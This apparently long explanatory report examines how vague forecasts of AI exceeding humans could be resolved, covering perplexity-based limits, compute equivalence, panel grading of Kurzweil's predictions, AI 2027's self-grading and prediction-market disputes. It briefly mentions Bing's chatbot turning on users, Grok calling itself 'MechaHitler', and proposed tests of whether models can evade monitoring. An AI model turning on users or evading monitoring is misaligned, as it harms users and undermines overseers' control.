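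Even when models share a tokenizer and a test text, a model has an advantage if its training data resemble the test. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided against measuring loss in an experiment with training data from different years. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, accepting noisier results. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly criticized OpenAI's figures, because recent models train more on code and their loss on code could therefore fall faster than their general ability rises.

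Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's worry. Ivanov measured the loss of models with downloadable weights on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to his conclusions. But he could not test OpenAI's models, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small.

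### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by its loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry track general intelligence by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, so perplexity could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

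Loss has practical advantages too. It doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning. It might also help them notice abilities that nobody has thought to test.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own loss figures, which Pachocki published. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the newer rate held, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months.

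Pachocki forecasts the loss to two decimal places but says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. A resolver could establish that a model had reached a loss of 0.69 and still have to decide whether its abilities were "transformative". Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki also called for "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the aim as limiting how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026), but they gave no number.

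Perplexity alone could not provide that number, because it compares models with each other and OpenAI's figures contain no human score. A tester could measure people's loss at guessing the next token, but people never practise that skill, and it has little to do with what anyone means by "smarter than people". To turn the proposal into a limit on how far models exceed humans, OpenAI would have to determine which loss corresponds to human ability, presumably by testing finished models against people on real work.

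### Lower loss, lower score

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His best evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's index, as 机器之心 reports them:

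| Model | Loss on OpenAI's text | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the benchmark index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss doesn't reflect this gain because testers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

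GPT-4.5 makes the problem worse because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so loss and the index rank the two models' intelligence in opposite orders. The order can change with the measure, even though it stays the same under any permitted rescaling of a single measure, which is why order seemed the safest thing for a resolver to use. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

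For most forecasts, the index is the better guide in this case. People who talk about a machine smarter than humans mean the finished system that they will use or compete with, and loss describes that system at an earlier stage of development. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A very low loss would therefore be good reason to think a model capable, but a high loss would not show that it was weak.

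The two measures don't change in a fixed ratio either. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 and the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 7 points, while between GPT-4 and o3 the loss fell by less than 0.01 and the score rose by 21. The relation has changed again since early 2026. 机器之心 reports that METR found the index has not accelerated nearly as much as OpenAI's loss has.

Ivanov estimated how much scores on Epoch AI's index rise when loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted their losses for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its loss and release date. At equal loss, models gained 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so the gain at equal loss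 was about half of the overall gain (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%).

This suggests that loss captures roughly half of what the index captures, at least for open models. Ivanov doubts that the result holds for the leading closed models, and OpenAI's record supports him. o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher at nearly constant loss. That is a pace of 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's average. OpenAI was introducing large-scale reinforcement learning at the time, however, and a company may get that gain only once.

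Kaplan also objects that developers could get around a rule based on loss. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers could make theirs look worse at little cost, for example by changing the training process near its end. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may still be highly capable. A company could lower its score on an index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results. Kaplan also expects that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would combine loss with an index of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

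### What more training compute would buy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is zero for an untrained model, so "10,000 times the compute" has a definite meaning. This suggests that "*k* times smarter" could also mean "as capable as a model the developer could have made with *k* times the compute and the same methods."

Counting training operations is a poor way to check whether machine intelligence has improved. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California's and New York's laws treat a model as a frontier model. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier for years without exceeding that threshold in one training run, because methods are improving so quickly. If he is right, the best model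 of 2035 could have used no more training compute than the models of 2026, and a resolver who only counted operations would conclude that nothing had improved.

The resolver therefore has to express improvements in methods as an equivalent increase in compute. Ho and colleagues combined their capability scores with data on each model's training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so a model trained a year later with the same number of operations counts as having had about six times as much compute.

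Patel and Han arrived at a much lower figure by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. These multiply to a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. Their experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the legal threshold, and left out reinforcement learning and everything companies keep secret, so the true figure for leading models is probably higher.

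Ho and colleagues' estimate could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that one number captures capability, and developers can tune their models to benchmarks, which would make software look better than it is. But outsiders have tended to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. If the same is true of other recent models, they reached their capabilities with less compute than estimated, and efficiency has grown faster than sixfold a year.

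This disagreement has a large effect on the dates. The table shows how long it would take to reach Wang's thousandfold and Son's ten-thousandfold multiples at each rate, first if developers never increased their compute and then if they used four times as much every year. The fourfold growth is an illustrative assumption.

| Multiple | 1.9 times a year, constant compute | 6 times a year, constant compute | 1.9 times a year, compute growing fourfold | 6 times a year, compute growing fourfold |
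|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.8 years | 3.9 years | 3.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10,000 | 14.3 years | 5.1 years | 4.5 years | 2.9 years |

Musk's "10 times better per year" is fairly modest on this reading. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, developers need to increase their compute by only two-thirds each year to reach his figure. If it grows only 1.9-fold, they need to increase their compute more than fivefold.

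Multiplying compute also improves capability less than the size of the multiple suggests. In the table's fastest case, a ten-thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, 0.6 units a year or about 13 points on the public index, that would add about 37 points. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, is 36 points below GPT-5. The difference between those two models is obvious to anyone who has used both, but that much progress took only about two years, and Son was describing a machine that would transform civilisation.

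The claims also lack a starting point, because Son and Wang compared machines with people, and a person's training can't be measured as a number of operations. A resolver could start from the first model that equalled a human and ask whether a later model performs as well as the first would have with 10,000 times the training compute. But the verdict would then depend on when AI reached human level, and the checklists and time horizons of 2026 give different answers for different kinds of work. The comparison is also partly hypothetical, because nobody will train a model with the methods of 2024 and 10,000 times the compute of 2024. There might not be enough text to do it, so the resolver would have to extrapolate a trend far beyond the data behind it.

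A compute reading is nevertheless close to what some forecasters had in mind. Kurzweil's billion was a ratio of calculations per second, and Son's IQ of 10,000 in 2017 rested on a count of transistors. But both were counting the capacity to run minds, not the compute needed to train them. In his 2024 letter, Son defines ASI by its intelligence and does not mention operations. A finding that the machines of 2035 were equivalent to 10,000 times the compute of the first human-level model would therefore be exact, but it would not resolve his claim.

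## Panels that grade old predictions

When no measurement settles a forecast, a resolver can ask people whether it came true. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did this twice with Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Kurzweil's billionfold multiple for 2045 is still 19 years away, but he also made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Most are about everyday technology. They depend on words such as "everywhere" and "routinely", which are about as vague as "smarter".

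### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Armstrong began by grading ten random predictions himself. In *Assessing Kurzweil* he reports that five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent and one could not be classified. He then recruited nine volunteers because he didn't want to rely on one person's judgment.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) describe breaking the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Volunteers marked each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, which stopped people from grading only the ones they had opinions about. A statement counted as true if it held by 2011, because "2009" was plainly meant as a round ten years from 1999. To guard against hindsight, the instructions stressed that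 a prediction had to be useful to someone planning ahead in 1999.

The volunteers made 531 judgments, an average of 59 each. One of them graded all 172 statements, about a third of the total judgments, but averaging by volunteer instead of by judgment changed the results by only about one percentage point. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% on the true side, 12 points lower than the first group, and 57% on the false side. Armstrong and colleagues give the second group less weight because its work was neither blinded nor randomised.

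Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned found far higher accuracy, with 102 of 108 predictions right (94%) or 127 of 147 (86%). The 127 include 12 that missed their date by a year or two, but the panel also allowed two years, so leniency about dates doesn't explain the gap. Leniency about borderline cases doesn't explain it either, because counting every panel verdict except an outright "false" as correct would still give him only 68%.

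Armstrong and colleagues still call 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They conclude that Kurzweil's model of exponential trends deserves more trust than his judgment of his own record.

### A larger panel for 2019

In 2020, Armstrong divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements. Of 46 people who signed up, 34 returned their grades, and 24 of those graded everything, for a total of 3,078 judgments. They used a scale from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false), and followed their intuition where Kurzweil's wording was ambiguous. Slashdot reports the shares for 2019, which were much worse for Kurzweil:

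| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the second panel had to judge the world as it was in 2019, without the two years' grace, and ignore the pandemic. Kurzweil's prediction that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, for example, was false in 2019 but true for much of 2020. But most of the predictions that the panel called false would still have been false two years later.

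Armstrong also published how much the graders disagreed, which is more useful to a resolver than the totals. He calculated the standard deviation of the grades for each statement, which is 0 if everybody agrees, 1.4 if the grades are spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the panel chooses "true" and the other half "false". The average across statements was 0.97. Ten graders would produce a standard deviation of 1 if four chose "false", three "weakly false", two "cannot decide" and one "weakly true".

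### Which words split the panel

The statement that caused the most disagreement said that a student without a computer is "rarely an issue" because computation is "everywhere". The runner-up said that electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks. It is tempting to blame the vague words, but the same words appear in statements that caused much less trouble:

| Statement, shortened | Elastic words | Standard deviation |
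|---|---|---|
| Students rarely suffer from lacking a computer | "everywhere", "rarely an issue" | 1.7 |
| Electronics have replaced spinning disks | "fully" | 1.6 |
| Computers are invisible, built into walls, desks and clothes | "largely", "everywhere" | 0.84 |
| Virtual reality includes a convincing sense of touch all over the body | "widely", "fully" | 0 |

The word "fully" split the panel over disks because the case was borderline. By 2019 many laptops had no spinning disk, but data centres still used them in large numbers, so the verdict depended on how strictly "fully" is read. The panel agreed about "fully convincing" virtual reality because hardly anybody had the technology, which made the claim false on any reading. In all, the panel was unanimous on five statements, and judged all of them false. They were all about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people.

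No statement got a unanimous "true". The prediction that a human underclass would continue to be an issue came closest, with an average grade of 1.3. The prediction that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a political problem was next, at 1.4.

Graders chose "cannot decide" most often for the statement that it was now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions. Scientists had known that long before 1999, so graders may have wondered whether it was a prediction at all.

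A panel can therefore resolve a vague forecast if the outcome is extreme enough. If the machines of 2035 beat people at everything, or still fail at most of what people do, 34 volunteers would probably agree on whether they are "smarter than humans" without a definition. They would disagree about AI as uneven as that of the mid-2020s, which got full marks in mathematics and none for forming new memories. Nothing in Armstrong's results suggests that a panel could tell whether machines were 1,000 or 10,000 times smarter than humans.

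### Dan Luu's stricter grading

The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, objected to how people read the 2019 figures. The 12% is a share of all judgments, not the share of predictions that came true. The figure would be the same if the whole panel called one statement in eight true, or if one grader in eight called every statement true. Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 averages (3%) round to "true", while 32 are 4.5 or higher.

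Luu is right about the pooled figure, but averaging underrates good predictions. If 29 of 34 graders (85%) call a statement true and five call it false, the average grade is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". When a panel is split, a resolver would do better to publish the distribution of grades, or at least the majority verdict alongside the average.

In his own review, Luu graded each prediction as written. He counted near misses as wrong and required every part of a statement joined by "and" to be true. He did not grade statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could refute them. But he gave credit when a prediction came true for a reason other than the one its author gave.

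Under these rules, Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% in the part of his book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon got 10%. Among people who don't call themselves futurists, the programmer Steve Yegge got 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 bets, but he mostly bets against people who have said something rash. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left one month after that deadline.

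Much of the difference between Luu's 7% for Kurzweil and Armstrong's figures comes from the scoring rules and the choice of predictions. Luu used a Wikipedia list covering several decades. In one item, Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Book-sized computers existed, but Luu marked the item false because the other sizes weren't in use.

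Luu also declined to grade Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second. He conceded that it was technically true but considered peak calculations per second a silly measure of a computer. He treated Kurzweil's comparison of a $4,000 computer with the human brain the same way. These are the predictions most like the billionfold multiple for 2045, so a grader with Luu's standards would presumably refuse to score it too, even if the hardware existed by then.

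Luu gave no score to John Naisbitt, whose 1982 bestseller *Megatrends* drew its forecasts from local newspapers. A typical forecast was that new information technologies would first serve old industrial tasks and then gradually give rise to new activities. Luu thought this was false but could see someone arguing that it was true. The only concrete prediction he found, about the price of a home computer in 2000, was wrong. A 0% score based on one prediction would have been absurd, especially as Luu thought Naisbitt's general picture of the future was better than those of most of the other forecasters. Luu's refusal to score him seems fair, but it creates a bad incentive, because Naisbitt avoided a low score by being vaguer than Kurzweil, who gave dates and details and received a 7%.

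### How counting rules change a hit rate

Luu graded Yegge's nine predictions by two standards. Four and a half (50%) came true on a strict reading, and seven or eight (78% to 89%) did with credit for getting the direction right.

Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued over whether the second half should be scored separately. One said that "A, though B" makes two separate claims. Another replied that B only clarified A, since anyone who predicts intelligent highways without mentioning local roads implies that local roads won't have changed.

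Correlated predictions cause a similar problem. If a forecaster expects faster chips and predicts them separately for laptops, phones and supercomputers, one good guess scores three points. In the five unanimous failures of 2019, one mistake about virtual reality counted against Kurzweil five times.

Suppose a forecaster wrote ten sentences, of which four came true, four failed, and two are too vague to judge. Three of the true ones are about faster chips, and three of the failures depend on virtual reality. The fourth failure lists four gadgets, one of which exists.

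| Counting rule | True | False | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all ten, with vague ones as misses | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Leave out the two vague ones | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Leave them out and split the list into four | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Leave them out and merge the three about chips | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Leave them out and merge the three about virtual reality | 4 | 2 | 67% |

Every row is defensible, and the highest hit rate is twice the lowest. A grader who sets the rules before looking at the results at least cannot choose them to get a particular answer.

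AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs prominent public predictions. In August 2026 it reported a hit rate of 20%, or one success in five. The four misses include Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which Marcus also judged to have failed. The rate excludes seven forecasts that were still open. Excluding them is sensible, but it can make forecasters look more accurate than they are in a ledger's early years, because a success can be recorded on the day it happens, while most failures can't be recorded until the deadline.

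None of these rules accounts for how hard a prediction was to make. Armstrong told his second panel to ignore difficulty, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Several of the Kurzweil predictions that Luu marked correct were similarly safe, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse. A hit rate of 50% on easy predictions may be worth less than 10% on hard ones, and it is difficult to tell which were hard once everybody knows what happened.

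### How "AI 2027" graded itself

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to spare its graders these arguments. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a detailed story of how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and filled the scenario with numbers. In February 2026 two of them published the results for its first year, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. These are the main quantities they checked:

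| Quantity | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon for coding | On the scenario's trend | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising | Behind the predicted pace |
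| Computing power | Rising | Mostly on pace, but the largest training run may not have grown |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expressed the results as a *pace of progress* instead of marking each prediction true or false. A pace of 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and was predicted to reach $500 billion about two months later. It took about six months, so the pace was around one third, whereas a true-or-false grade would have recorded only a miss.

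*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, the paper averages within each category first and then across categories, as a footnote explains. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A year of the scenario takes about 18 months of real time at 65%, and about 14 months at 84%.

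The pace can also be used to project later dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the original, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This makes a pace more useful than a hit rate to someone waiting on a forecast for 2035. The projection assumes that events follow the predicted course at a different speed.

The estimate has since changed a lot. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The November figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier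 ones because they averaged several quantities, while it rests on a single quantity that METR could place only between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

### What the forecaster knows and what the forecaster wants

The time horizons entry in the table shows why a forecaster can be both the best-informed grader and the least trusted. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the AI Futures Project's model was supposed to predict, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error. An outsider in 2026 would naturally have graded the group against the published curve. Only the forecasters could say what they had intended, and the intended trajectory happened to give them a better result. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both numbers so that readers could choose between them.

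Inside knowledge also helped in grading the prediction about the speed-up of AI research. The AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI tools were helping researchers in early 2025, before a METR study found that the tools slowed programmers down. In a discussion on its blog, the project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Comparing those two estimates makes it look as if there was almost no progress that year, although there was. On the site Second Thoughts, one of the graders corrected a reader who thought a score of 17% was the amount of speed-up, when it described the pace of progress.

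The scenario's prose predictions leave graders more room to be lenient. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo saw no especially large use of Slack but judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct, where Luu would presumably have marked a miss. They were less lenient about the top AI company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and they put at zero to two. Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo's co-author, was even more lenient about Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement on Astral Codex Ten, says "He got it all right" but then lists several things Kokotajlo got wrong.

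Outside reviewers can also be more lenient than the forecasters themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, found that events were about one month behind the scenario. A one-month delay after roughly six months means progress at about 83% of the predicted pace, whereas the forecasters later estimated 65%.

Forecasters do not always want to have been right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded his own March 2025 forecasts and found them too slow. The admission is candid, but it also supports the thesis in his title. A reader of any self-assessment therefore has to ask which result would help the author's argument.

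The gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the panel's 42% could likewise reflect both his greater knowledge and his interest in a high score. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers might not have known about recent technology, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's defence of each prediction to see how many verdicts changed. That would have been a good experiment, because most of the gap would have closed if the panel had misunderstood him, but not if he had graded himself too generously.

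Graders can limit their own discretion in advance, whether they are reviewing their own predictions or someone else's. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dated his predictions 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years, as Brooks (2021) recalls in his third review. *Predictions Scorecard* sets out his colour code, which uses red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic, so the record shows which way he errs. The outside review *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and it states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It finds three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The share on track is three out of four if the last two groups are excluded, or three out of eight if they are included.

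It makes sense for the forecaster to explain the wording of a prediction and for other people to grade it, as long as the explanation comes first. "AI 2027" predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot turning on its users, and a footnote in the original limited this to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged. When xAI's Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" that July, graders could apply the footnote's test, though Lifland and Kokotajlo found the case too mixed to settle. Masayoshi Son could add a similar footnote to his forecast of AI 10,000 times smarter than humans, saying whether he means one person or everybody, and it would be far more useful if he wrote it in 2026 than in 2035.

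## How prediction markets settle badly worded questions

Unlike volunteers who grade old predictions, who can disagree harmlessly, prediction platforms have to reach a single verdict on each question, often with money at stake, so they have written rules for badly worded questions. Metaculus collects and scores its users' probabilities, without betting. Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Manifold is similar but uses play money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column from early 2026, puts the number of verdicts at about a thousand a month on Polymarket and nearly five thousand on Kalshi.

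### From the question to the verdict

A question settles according to its *resolution criteria*, the text beneath the title, rather than the title itself. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract and gives them priority over any background notes on the same page. But the outcome can still depend on a disputed word. In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and Washington announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket's criteria defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The market settled on No, and traders who had bet on Yes argued about what the United States had intended.

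Many criteria avoid arguments over wording by naming a source, but then that source's mistakes can decide the outcome. Kalshi promised to settle a market on the Oscars audience when a major news outlet published the figure. The New York Times printed a number within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi kept to the first. Polymarket had a worse case with a market on the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian capture that, according to Astral Codex Ten, had definitely not happened, and Polymarket settled on Yes. The institute later said the change was unapproved.

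If a source disappears before the deadline, Metaculus administrators look for a "functional equivalent", unless the question's terms limit it to that source or require them to cancel it. Polymarket's guide, *Understanding Resolution Criteria*, similarly allows archived copies or equivalent sources.

The platforms differ most in who decides how a question settles. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes Kalshi's procedure and Polymarket's token vote.

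| | Metaculus | Polymarket | Kalshi | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Administrators, or a named council for important questions | Anyone can propose an answer; token holders vote if objections persist | Staff | The person who wrote the question |
| What an objection can lead to | Administrators correct the verdict | A second proposal, then a vote | A committee reviews ambiguous cases | Moderators overrule the writer |
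| What happens if the wording fails | Administrators cancel the question | The company may add "Additional context" for the voters | The committee decides | The writer can settle on a percentage |

Polymarket has the most elaborate appeals process. According to its documentation, a person who proposes an answer posts a bond, typically $750, and loses it if the answer is wrong or premature. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands. An objector must post the same amount, which starts a second round. If someone objects in that round too, the question goes to the holders of UMA, a separate cryptocurrency, who debate it for a day or two and then vote for about two more days. Polymarket says 0.2% of its contracts reach this stage, according to a news report on Webull. Most of those cases aren't about what the question means. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 3,323 UMA votes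 and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown".

Metaculus will correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong. If someone complains about unclear criteria after a question has closed, and nobody raised the problem while it was open, Metaculus requires stronger evidence. This seems sensible, because forecasters who have just lost have an incentive to look for ambiguities.

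The last resort is to cancel the question. Since April 2023, Metaculus has had two ways to do this. A question is *Ambiguous* if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. Administrators *annul* it if the facts are clear but its wording doesn't determine the answer. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score.

Manifold's question writers have more freedom. A writer who can't decide may settle a question at, say, 30%, so that 100 Yes shares pay 30 units of play money and 100 No shares pay 70. Writers may also bet on questions they will judge themselves. Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, recalls that nearly everyone he first told about this thought it was crazy. According to an early Manifold FAQ, nothing would happen to a writer who gave a wrong verdict, but according to the current FAQ, verdicts in some markets may be overruled. Manifold has also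 stopped writers from cancelling questions in ordinary cases, because cancellations were taking back profits that traders had already cashed out.

### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market called "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, had dressed in military style since the Russian invasion. The market covered public appearances between 22 May and 30 June. Traders exchanged over $200 million in it, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). This trading volume counts a share again each time somebody resells it, so less money than that depended on the verdict.

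Zelensky then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders considered this a suit, while others pointed out that the pieces didn't match and that he wore no tie. Some proposed resolving the question as Yes and some as No. Others objected to both proposals, and the question went to a vote.

The voters deciding whether Zelensky had worn a suit had to weigh their own precedent against news coverage that conflicted with it. In an earlier market, they had ruled that the jacket he wore to the Pope's funeral was not a suit, because most news organisations had avoided the word. By the summer, reporters had begun to use it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the voters switched sides several times before settling on No. A well-known menswear commentator said that the outfit met the technical definition but that "most people would not think of that as a suit".

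Losing traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, denied any manipulation. The outcome doesn't show who was right, because an honest voter could have chosen either answer. But later investigations show that the people who decide such disputes often have money on them:

- A Wall Street Journal analysis found that at least 60% of active UMA voters were linked to Polymarket accounts, and that about one dispute in five had a voter with a stake in the result (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*).
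- Barron's (2026) examined 50 random votes from a four-month period. In 36 of them some voters had open bets on the question, and every one of those voters sided with their bet.
- The Journal also found that in most disputes the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes, as The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May Bitcoin sale* reports.

The first two findings differ widely, at 20% and 72% of disputes. They cover different periods, and the reporters may have matched wallets to bettors differently. Voters who side with their own bets may also be honest, since someone who sincerely thinks the jacket is a suit will buy Yes and then vote Yes. A better test would compare voters with and without bets on the same disputes.

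Polymarket defended its system in a statement to Barron's by saying that voters must put up tokens and lose some of them if they vote incorrectly. In practice, "incorrectly" means "with the minority", since there is no other answer to check against. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, explains that this usually works because each voter tries to guess how the rest will vote, and the truth is the obvious answer to converge on. That is fine for a football score, but when the dispute is about whether a jacket is a suit, no answer is obvious, and a voter who wants to keep his tokens should try to vote the same way as the largest wallets. The survey found that five wallets held 45.6% of the votes. The system is therefore least reliable when the wording is vague, which is when a resolver is most needed.

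Voters almost always follow Polymarket's recommendation on how to settle a question. In March 2025, however, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States pushed for a Yes resolution, which Astral Codex Ten considers plainly wrong. A Polymarket employee recommended No with only two minutes left in the vote. When it became clear that Yes would win anyway, Polymarket changed its recommendation to Yes.

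Disputes over ordinary words have continued. In June 2026, traders in a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran were arguing about the word "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

### A list of tests for "weakly general AI"

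Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (January 2020) replaces the vague phrase "weakly general" with four tests, all of which a single unified system must pass.

| Test | Requirement | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test equivalent to the silver level of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | The contest has ended, so somebody must decide what is equivalent |
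| Winograd schemas | Work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences that require common sense | Became easy within a few years |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Outsiders can't check the training data |
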